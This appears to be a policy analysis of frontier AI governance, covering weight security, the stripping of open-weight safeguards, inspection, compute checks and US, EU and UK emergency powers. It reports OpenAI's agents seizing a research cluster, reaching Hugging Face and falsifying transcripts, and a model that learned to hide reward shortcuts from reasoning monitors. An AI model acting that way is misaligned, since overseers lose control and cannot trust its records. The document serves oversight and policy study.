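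*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research institute RAND, defines the usual scale for weight security. It has five levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Software updates, strong passwords |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Encrypted storage, tighter control of accounts and devices |
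| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few copies, on monitored systems that few people can reach |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Encryption that continues while the chips use the weights, strict limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same agencies | Isolated networks, purpose-built hardware, physical limits on bandwidth |

The scale is based on a list of 38 ways to attack. The RAND team estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A lab is only as secure as its defense against the easiest of these attacks, so excellent encryption does little to protect the weights if an engineer with access takes a bribe.

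Labs don't publicly state which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which is hard to reconcile with SL3. Anthropic gave a partial indication of its level in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 that were designed to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. That is roughly SL3, and well below what a government would want for a model it considers a strategic asset.

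*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for the top security level, where the attacker's expertise may be years ahead of anything public. It also aims to keep researchers productive, since labs constantly run experiments on their weights and isolating the weights slows that work. If only one lab isolates its weights, it falls behind its rivals, so a legal minimum for everyone may be easier to accept than a voluntary one.

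Current law sets no such minimum. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House, has a similar provision for "nonpublic" weights. A developer could describe weak security accurately and comply with either. The Under Secretary could use the federal bill's minimum requirements for safety frameworks to require something like SL3. That requirement would still apply only to large developers, so a well-funded lab with no revenue would have no duty under the bill to protect its weights, even though they might be just as valuable to a thief.

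The two texts differ more on reporting. California treats a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act covers any unauthorised access. The federal version is better because the authorities have the best chance of tracing a stolen copy before anyone has used it. But the 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. As SecurityWeek noted in 2024, an intruder can copy weights and leave the original file unchanged, so a lab that doesn't monitor its outgoing data may never detect the theft or have to report it.

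A regulator could check for this by hiring testers to smuggle out a dummy file as large as the real weights, then measuring how much they moved before an alarm went off. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to test their defences regularly, share the details with an agency on request, and protect the whole development environment against inside and outside threats. Inside threats may include AI systems as well as people. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents took control of one of its research clusters.

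### Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model

A developer that publishes weights usually trains the model to refuse dangerous requests first, but anyone who downloads it can undo this training. A short round of fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and other methods bypass them by interfering with the model's internal calculations while it runs. A downloader can also leave out the classifiers that protect a hosted model. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), in a November report on Chinese open-weight models, put the cost of stripping one recent model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

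Safety training is easy to undo because it mostly hides knowledge that the model still has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to make models resist tampering consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material.

The researchers listed terms linked to biological threats and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them, about 8 percent of the total. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, while the other used a small classifier during the last stage of training to keep harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters, and found that filtering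 caused no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. After 10,000 steps, the models still had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics than an unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

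This is a real advance, but 10,000 steps is a small attack. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 at a rental price of $4 per chip per hour. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more, but a serious attacker would have a much larger budget.

Filtering also fails if somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it without a model's help. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so when a model can read a hundred papers and work out a procedure from them.

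Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They trained small models from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and every 50 training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one.

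| Safeguard, on a model with about 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuning text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| The same, plus "unlearning" after training | 0.15 million |
| Removing individual medical words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression required about 20 times as much text as filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work even better at frontier scale, though nobody has shown that. The barrier was still tiny in absolute terms. The attack took about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, and one A100 chip running at its rated speed would finish them in about 40 seconds.

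The results look much worse than those in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the two teams used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions about threats. A law requiring "tamper-resistant" weights would have to name the measure, the attacker's budget and the kinds of attack that count, because otherwise developers could choose the measure that suited them.

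Some developers of biological models already filter their data. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms such as humans, and ESM3-open, a model of proteins, leaves out many viral proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Filtering seems harder to apply to hacking, since training a model to write secure software also teaches it a good deal about breaking software.

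### What a release adds

Even a model that loses its safeguards easily may do little harm if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already pose. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk the central test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) because critics of open models often described dangers without checking whether search engines posed them too.

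How much a model some months behind the frontier appears to add depends on what it is compared with. In September 2026, an American lab reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Compared with the stronger hosted models available by September, Zhipu's model might seem to have added nothing.

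But those hosted models came with filters, and the labs could ban a customer who kept trying to bypass them. For an attacker, the relevant comparison is with other models without working safeguards. According to the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Its release therefore added to the risk, even though it was behind the frontier.

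Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is an easier case. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. Anyone who wanted a downloadable model to write malicious code could already have used Kimi. Ergo's marginal risk in that area is therefore probably small, though coding scores are only a rough guide to hacking ability and don't measure biological capabilities.

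Mistral's Large 4 is best known for having a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026), but its size alone doesn't show its marginal risk. To measure that risk, a regulator would need to remove the safeguards from Large 4 and its open-weight rivals and run the same dangerous-capability tests on all of them.

A delay of several months also helps more against some dangers than others. Companies can fix many software flaws in five months, but nobody can immunize people against a new virus in that time.

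The test's main weakness is that small additions accumulate. Suppose a regulator blocks any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 5 percentage points over the best model already available. Ten successive releases that each add 2 points would all pass, but together they would add 20. The FRONTIER Act avoids this because it doesn't count other foundation models as public sources. The drawback is that Amazon could get no credit for Kimi's earlier release, even if blocking Ergo would protect nobody.

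The baseline of a world without AI could determine which models need serious testing before release, and the baseline of the best existing open-weight model could determine whether withholding a model would do any good.

### The case for openness

Irreversibility is also the main reason many users want open weights. A hospital or foreign ministry running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026. It also would not have had to send patient records or diplomatic papers to another company, and no supplier could have quietly made its model worse.

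Openness also lets people study and improve models without a lab's permission. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so others could examine how removing part of the training data changes a model. Researchers can do some of this work through a hosted service, but they can't inspect or alter the weights, and the lab decides which experiments to allow. Biologists whom Fable's filters blocked for months, and security researchers still waiting for approval to write test exploits, have particular reason to value a model they can use without approval.

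There is also a political argument for releasing weights. If only a few companies hold the best models, those companies and the governments that can give them orders decide who may use them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open-weight models with enabling new research and broadening access to powerful tools, though it accepts that nobody can contain them after release. Price is another argument for release, since Ergo costs about a tenth as much to run as Opus 5.5. A small company can also adapt an open-weight model to its own work.

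Restricting American releases could also send users to Chinese models. The House committees found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands, and their first group of recommendations is about building one. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

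These arguments are strong enough to rule out a general restriction on open weights. Most open-weight models do a great deal of good and add little to catastrophic risk. The arguments are much weaker for a model that, once stripped of its safeguards, would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. A hospital's wish for a dependable model doesn't reduce that risk, and the hospital could probably manage with a less capable one. A rule should therefore depend on what a model can do without its safeguards, and should apply to very few releases.

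### What a national rule can reach

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in allied countries. It exempted open-weight models and, as a rough test of marginal risk, closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The rule would therefore have restricted a lab that wanted to send its weights to a data centre abroad, but not one that wanted to publish them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

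Publication by foreign companies is now the harder problem, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The House committees compare them to the Huawei equipment that Congress had to spend $5 billion removing from American networks. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower, because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

The committees' examples show how little an American law could act on. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A law would therefore have had no payment to block or contract to cancel. The Commerce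 Department had already put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to a company, but Zhipu still gave its model away.

| Who | What a US rule could do | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer, such as Amazon | Require tests or a delay before release | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| A foreign developer, such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi | Restrict its supply of chips, or fine it if it has American assets or revenue | Its decision to publish |
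| An American business that runs the model | Require disclosure, or ban the model from some uses | Renamed versions inside other products |
| An American website that hosts the files | Order it to remove them | Copies on foreign sites |
| An attacker with a private copy | Punish the attack | Preparation that nobody sees |

The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also covers. Such a ban could protect a power company from depending on a model it can't trust, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same model to attack the company. The committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in September and October with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting which models the banks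 could use would not have prevented the breaches.

The FRONTIER Act could apply to a foreign developer because it covers entities that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", but a company with no assets or paying customers in the United States could ignore the fines. That may change as Chinese developers start to charge, because a government can block a payment more easily than a download. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

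The bill's emergency orders would apply by default to modified versions of a model. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone who had downloaded the weights and was acting independently could keep using them.

Britain has even less leverage. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) observes that most of the leading open and closed models come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. Among ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework, it lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" separately from the lack of power to halt a deployment. The distinction is sensible, because an order to halt comes too late once the weights are public.

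Stronger safeguards would therefore have to apply before publication, but the FRONTIER Act lets the developer publish the required report at the same time as the weights. That is tolerable for a hosted model, because the lab can still withdraw it if a reader finds a mistake. For weights, the law should require the report some weeks earlier, and the report should include tests by people who have tried to remove the safeguards on a realistic budget. A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service first, so that outsiders have time to find problems while the developer can still switch it off.

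Domestic rules of this kind would bind Amazon, and European ones could bind Mistral, but Moonshot and Zhipu could still publish whenever they liked. The Commons committee wants a global convention on AI safety and is taking evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure one. Unless China joins, the best open-weight model available to an attacker will probably be one that no Western regulator could test before release.

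## Testing, inspecting and stopping a model

An official who reads a lab's safety framework, its declared training compute and its description of its filters may still be unable to tell whether any of it is true. To enforce a rule on the technology, a regulator has to see the model and its records, or send somebody who can, and it needs the power to stop the model if the findings are bad enough. British regulators have no statutory power to do either with a frontier model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on voluntary cooperation. That doesn't guarantee that AISI will get access to new models before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment of a model differs from the company's.

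### What each level of access can check

Evaluators can work with anything from an ordinary account to a desk inside the lab.

| Access | Claims an evaluator can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | How often the filters block harmful and harmless requests | What the model could do without filters |
| A version without safeguards | Whether the model has a dangerous ability | How well the safeguards resist someone who has the weights |
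| The weights, with permission to retrain copies | Whether safeguards survive tampering, and whether the model behaves well only when it expects a reward | What the lab did during training |
| Training records, logs and written reasoning | How much compute the lab used, what training rewarded, whether test agents left their sandbox | Anything the lab or the model kept out of the records |
| A place inside the lab | Whether staff follow the safety framework and act on alerts | Whatever staff choose not to mention |

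An inspector who signs up as an ordinary customer tests exactly what customers get, which is an advantage over much deeper access. But when a filter blocks a request, the inspector doesn't learn whether the model could have carried it out.

To find that out, evaluators need a version with the filters off and, ideally, without the training that makes it refuse. They also need to know how that version relates to the one the lab sells. AISI found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better at attacking networks than the one it had tested first. A lab could give evaluators a hash of the weights they tested, and a regulator could compare it with a hash of the weights on the lab's servers. The hashes will differ if the tested version lacks safety training, so the lab would also have to document every step between the two versions.

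Testing some claims about a model requires changing its weights. Højmark and colleagues had to retrain copies of a model to learn whether it was trying to please its grader, and testing tamper resistance requires trying to tamper with the model. Evaluators can do this by sending training jobs to the lab's own machines and getting back the results. Taking the weights elsewhere would create another copy that could be stolen.

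An auditor needs access to records and staff to check claims about a lab's conduct. METR needed the transcripts to learn how OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face in July, because no test of the model in August could have revealed it. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would give a large developer's auditor access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer could still require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and could restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for a document about weight security, but they would severely hamper an auditor who had to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, as METR did at OpenAI.

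### Checking a declared compute figure

The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers, but it doesn't require any of them to report how many operations they used. Its auditors would visit only companies that already count as large developers, so they might never visit a lab that wrongly placed itself just under the threshold. The EU at least requires developers to notify the Commission when a model crosses its threshold.

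Cloud companies have the cheapest evidence. Suppose a lab declares 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and its provider's invoices show that it rented 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which puts a ceiling on the total:

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶

Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and often reach only 30 to 50 percent of their rated speed. The declared figure implies 39 percent, which is believable, but an efficient lab might reach 48 percent, which would have put this one over the threshold. The ceiling also doubles if the lab trained with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If the lab had rented only 5,000 chips for the same period, the inspector could have cleared it using the invoices alone, but in this case the inspector has to look at the training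 records.

The inspector can use those records for a second calculation of the training compute. The inspector can count the parameters in the weights file, say 450 billion. The training log might show 1.5 million steps of 20 million tokens each, or 30 trillion tokens in total. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token then gives 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the declared figure.

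A lab could falsify the log, so the inspector might pick two copies of the model saved 1,000 steps apart and repeat the training between them. If the result closely matches the later copy, the logged data and settings are probably real for that stretch. Repeating 1,000 of 1.5 million steps would take 1,000 H100s about a day and a half at 40 percent of their rated speed. The inspector should choose the stretch after the lab hands over the log, or the lab could record one stretch accurately and invent the rest.

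An inspector can check the electricity meters of a lab that owns its data centres and so has no invoices for rented computing. An H100 might draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so a training run on 40,000 of them would need about 56 megawatts. If the meter showed 110 megawatts throughout the run, an inspector would want to know what the extra power was for. The lab could answer that other chips were serving customers, and the meter reading wouldn't show whether that was true.

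The main weakness of checking one run at a time is that a lab could do its pretraining with one provider and its reinforcement learning with another, perhaps through an affiliate abroad, and each set of records would look fine. An inspector therefore needs a list of every site the lab uses and an account of how it divided all its chip time among training, experiments, customers and idling. Hours missing from that account are easier to find than a hidden training run. The FRONTIER Act does not require cloud companies to report, so it would give officials no independent list to compare with the lab's own.

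### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and inspectors can search this text for signs of cheating or deception. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes how a lab can damage this evidence by accident. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

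Someone reading the model's reasoning would have missed about 11 of every 100 shortcuts without the penalty and 36 with it. The penalty taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts rather than to stop taking them, so an inspector who only counted admissions would have wrongly reported a big improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

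A law could require labs to follow that practice, or at least to disclose any training that rewards or penalises the reasoning. Compliance is fairly easy to check, because the training code specifies which text the grader reads. The law should also require labs to keep the original reasoning for some period and show it to inspectors, since customers often see only a summary.

A flat ban on penalties would be harder to justify. A lab might find a better design that does some of its reasoning in numbers nobody can read, and a law requiring readable text would prevent the lab from using it. It seems better to require the lab to tell the regulator beforehand and show how else it will monitor the model.

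Even untouched reasoning is incomplete evidence, as the 11.2 percent figure shows, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts. Inspectors should therefore compare what a model wrote with tamper-proof records of what it did.

### Who does the checking

Senators drafting a frontier AI bill in September 2026 disagreed mainly about who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts.

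Government institutes have the advantage that no lab pays them, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that a private tester may not have. Conflicts of interest can still arise in government. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of its science committee, objected to the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, keeping that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic.

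The FRONTIER Act would rely on private checkers of two kinds. The largest developers would need both.

| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Question | Did the lab follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the lab's safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
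| Government licence | No | Yes |

The verifier is supposed to judge whether the lab achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", the bill's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk. This is meant to keep a lab from passing the audit just by following a weak framework. The verifier's report would go to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't edit it first. The lab would have 14 days to answer the recommendations, and the verifier would have another 7 to judge the answer.

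The bill would fine a very large developer for refusing access or missing these deadlines, but not expressly for rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which may or may not address such a rejection.

The lab would also choose and pay its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill's main safeguard is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the lab didn't carry out. A verifier would be tempted to protect itself by flagging every conceivable weakness. That is better than approving everything, but a long list of concerns can make the serious ones harder to spot. Victims could sue a licensed verifier only over a death or serious injury, and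 they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence.

Finding enough verifiers may take a while. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed the first verifier the next day, the deadline for today's very large developers to hire one would fall about a year and a half after enactment. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry.

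The bill would override state rules on third-party audits, so if it passed, developers might never have to undergo the annual audits in Illinois SB 315.

Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in the labs with "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. They would supplement tests by an agency or a licensed organisation. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that auditors would simulate cyberattacks to see whether they could steal the model's weights.

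Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and speak directly to employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. A Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

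*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already argued in September that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. He suggests that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

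The October terms partly answer his objection, since an evaluator who can publish a damning report has some power even without legal authority. He is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and it would be most tempted to do so after bad findings. A statute could prevent that, and could also change who pays for evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what embedded evaluators should be able to see. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That is a lot of money to come from the company under evaluation and a firm that helps businesses deploy AI. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay a registration fee, and a similar levy could let the regulator choose and pay the evaluators.

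The social ties are harder to avoid. Most people who know how to evaluate a frontier model have worked at a lab or with people who work at one. A strict ban on these ties would exclude many of the best evaluators, so it is probably more realistic to require them to hold no shares in the lab and wait some years before taking a job there.

### Incident reports

Evaluators can't observe every use of a model, and some of the best evidence about it comes from what it has already done. The laws differ on which incidents developers must report and how soon.

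| Law or bill | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception by the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic harm; any unauthorised access to weights; any loss of control; some deception by the model | 72 hours, and 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk |
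| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily, interprets the last phrase as deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Britain has no mandatory incident reporting. After the Hugging Face break-in, the House of Commons letter asked the government which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. The business committee later listed the lack of mandatory reporting as one of its ten gaps.

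When a reporting deadline starts to run matters more than how short it is. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's security staff noticed the Hugging Face attack on 19 July 2026, so a report would have been due by 22 July if the bill had been in force and had covered the model. But a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about the agents on 27 June. If that was enough for a reasonable belief that the company had lost control of the model, the report would have been due on 30 June, and filing it on 22 July would have been 22 days late. Each late day counts as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so the fine could have reached $22 million.

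OpenAI would surely have argued that one alarm proved nothing. Under this rule, a lab can postpone the deadline by not investigating its alarms. The deadline might work better if it ran from any severe alert that the lab hasn't ruled out within a day or two. The regulator would receive more false reports, but reading many of them would be worthwhile to learn about an attack three weeks earlier.

Officials should also be careful when comparing labs by their number of reports. A lab with good monitoring will notice more incidents than one with none, so a count alone would make it look worse. Reports are most useful when an evaluator can follow them up, for instance by checking whether other labs have the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act would help with this by requiring each report to explain whether the incident involved internal use. It would also let members of the public report incidents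 confidentially, though the Under Secretary would be required to review only the reports from developers.

Other labs and outside researchers would learn much less. From 2028, Congress and the President would get an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. That protects trade secrets, but an engineer couldn't learn which flaw to fix from a line such as "four labs lost control of a model". Some information may also need to cross borders, and Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China.

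### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a particular model if the Secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The finding must be in writing, with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them; otherwise, no assessment is required. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement.

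The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm, a literal reading covers a present or impending risk even if the harm is years away. A model that could help design a weapon next year arguably presents that risk today. Courts might read "imminent" more strictly, but the drafters should settle the meaning themselves, because the power is very broad on the literal reading and quite narrow on the stricter one.

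In an emergency, the Secretary can act before making the full finding, by issuing a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The longest timetable looks like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
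| By day 3 | Congress receives a copy |
| By day 10 | The developer may ask for a hearing |
| By day 40 | The Secretary decides the case after the hearing and must show that adequate evidence supports the order |
| Day 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 90 days after a final order | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

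A developer that asks for its hearing on the first day gets a decision by day 31. The provisional order lapses by day 38 at the latest, because it can't outlast the decision by more than a week. If the developer doesn't ask for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order once the ten days have passed. Renewals last up to 90 days each, and the bill doesn't limit their number.

An order can stop all use of the model, or it can apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while particular safeguards are missing. The Secretary could, for example, let a hospital keep using a hosted model while blocking anyone from fine-tuning it. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers later models that the developer trains in substantial part on the original model's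 outputs, so a lab couldn't get around it by distilling the model.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force unless that court ruled otherwise, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court might never examine its factual basis.

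### Other powers to stop a model

| Law or proposal | Who decides | What the power covers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | Training, release and internal use |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The government; companies could challenge the decision in federal court | Release of certain models judged unsafe |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | A model that presents that risk |
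| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | The government, through a defined administrative process | Commercial release, and internal training and use |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Availability on the European market, including recall |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | Nothing |

Stan reported in September that the Senate negotiators hadn't published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Their draft would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This would let officials act on bad design before any emergency, though it leaves open what counts as adequate design. A power over release alone would not have covered the research model in OpenAI's July incident, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

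Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. This could still be quick, since American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. Evidence is a harder problem than speed, because on the first day of an emergency the government may have only an incident report and a verifier's concerns, and a judge may reasonably want more.

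Amodei's November principles go further than the leaked bill. They would let the government block a model that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public", and Deutscher reports that Amodei would also have it block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote the same day that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive thresholds. Under such a rule, the lab has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas section 8 requires the Secretary to show that it is dangerous. When tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's were on advanced weapons, the burden of proof alone may determine whether a model is blocked.

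The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or have experts do so, and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. If it finds a serious problem, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. They apply to a lab in California only through its European business, so the Commission could get a model off the European market but could not stop the lab from using it at home.

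The business committee says Britain lacks powers to halt a deployment, gain access, carry out independent verification and require evidence of safety before release. These gaps make each other worse. Parliament could create the power to halt a model fairly quickly, but a minister without access would have to rely on press reports and whatever the lab chose to share when deciding whether to use it.

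### Error, delay and misuse

A mistaken order can be expensive. If the Secretary stopped a training run on 40,000 chips that rent for $4 an hour each, 45 days of idle time would cost about $173 million. The lab could reduce the loss by using the chips for something else, and it could later resume training from a saved copy. Stopping a popular hosted model would hurt many more people, because businesses and hospitals would suddenly lose access to it.

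A missed danger could cost far more. The bill's own threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion. An order that cost $173 million and was sure to prevent $1 billion in damage would be worth issuing if the chance of that damage exceeded about 17 percent. When many lives are at stake, a much smaller chance would justify an order. But the finding doesn't have to include a probability, and officials and judges could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether 1 percent is enough. The Secretary's published methods would be the natural place to settle that.

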